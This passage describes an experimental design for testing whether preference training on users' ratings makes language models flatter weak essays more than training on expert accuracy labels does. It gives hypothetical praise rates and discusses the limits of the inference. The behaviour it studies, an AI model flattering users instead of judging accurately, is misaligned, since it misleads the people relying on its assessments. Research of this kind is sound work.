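1. Take an open model's checkpoint from just before preference optimization.
2. Collect pairs of replies to the same prompts and label them twice, once with users' ratings and once with the judgments of experts who reward accuracy.
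3. Train three copies of the checkpoint on each set of labels, using different random seeds.
4. Give all six models the thousand weak essays and compare how often they praise them.

Suppose the models trained on users' ratings praise 22%, 25% and 27% of the essays, and the other models praise 14%, 16% and 17%. The averages differ by 9 points and the two groups don't overlap, so the labels probably caused the difference. The researcher should then repeat the experiment with another base model, because the effect may depend on what the first one had already learned.

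Such an experiment would show that training on users' ratings can increase flattery, but a 9-point increase in a small open model could correspond to 2 or 20 points in a commercial one. The size of the effect would depend on the amount of rating data, the strength of the training and the later training stages. To attribute the original 25-point gap to this choice, the researcher would also need evidence that the first developer trained on users' ratings and the second did not. Only the first developer could measure the ratings' effect directly, by retraining its model without them.
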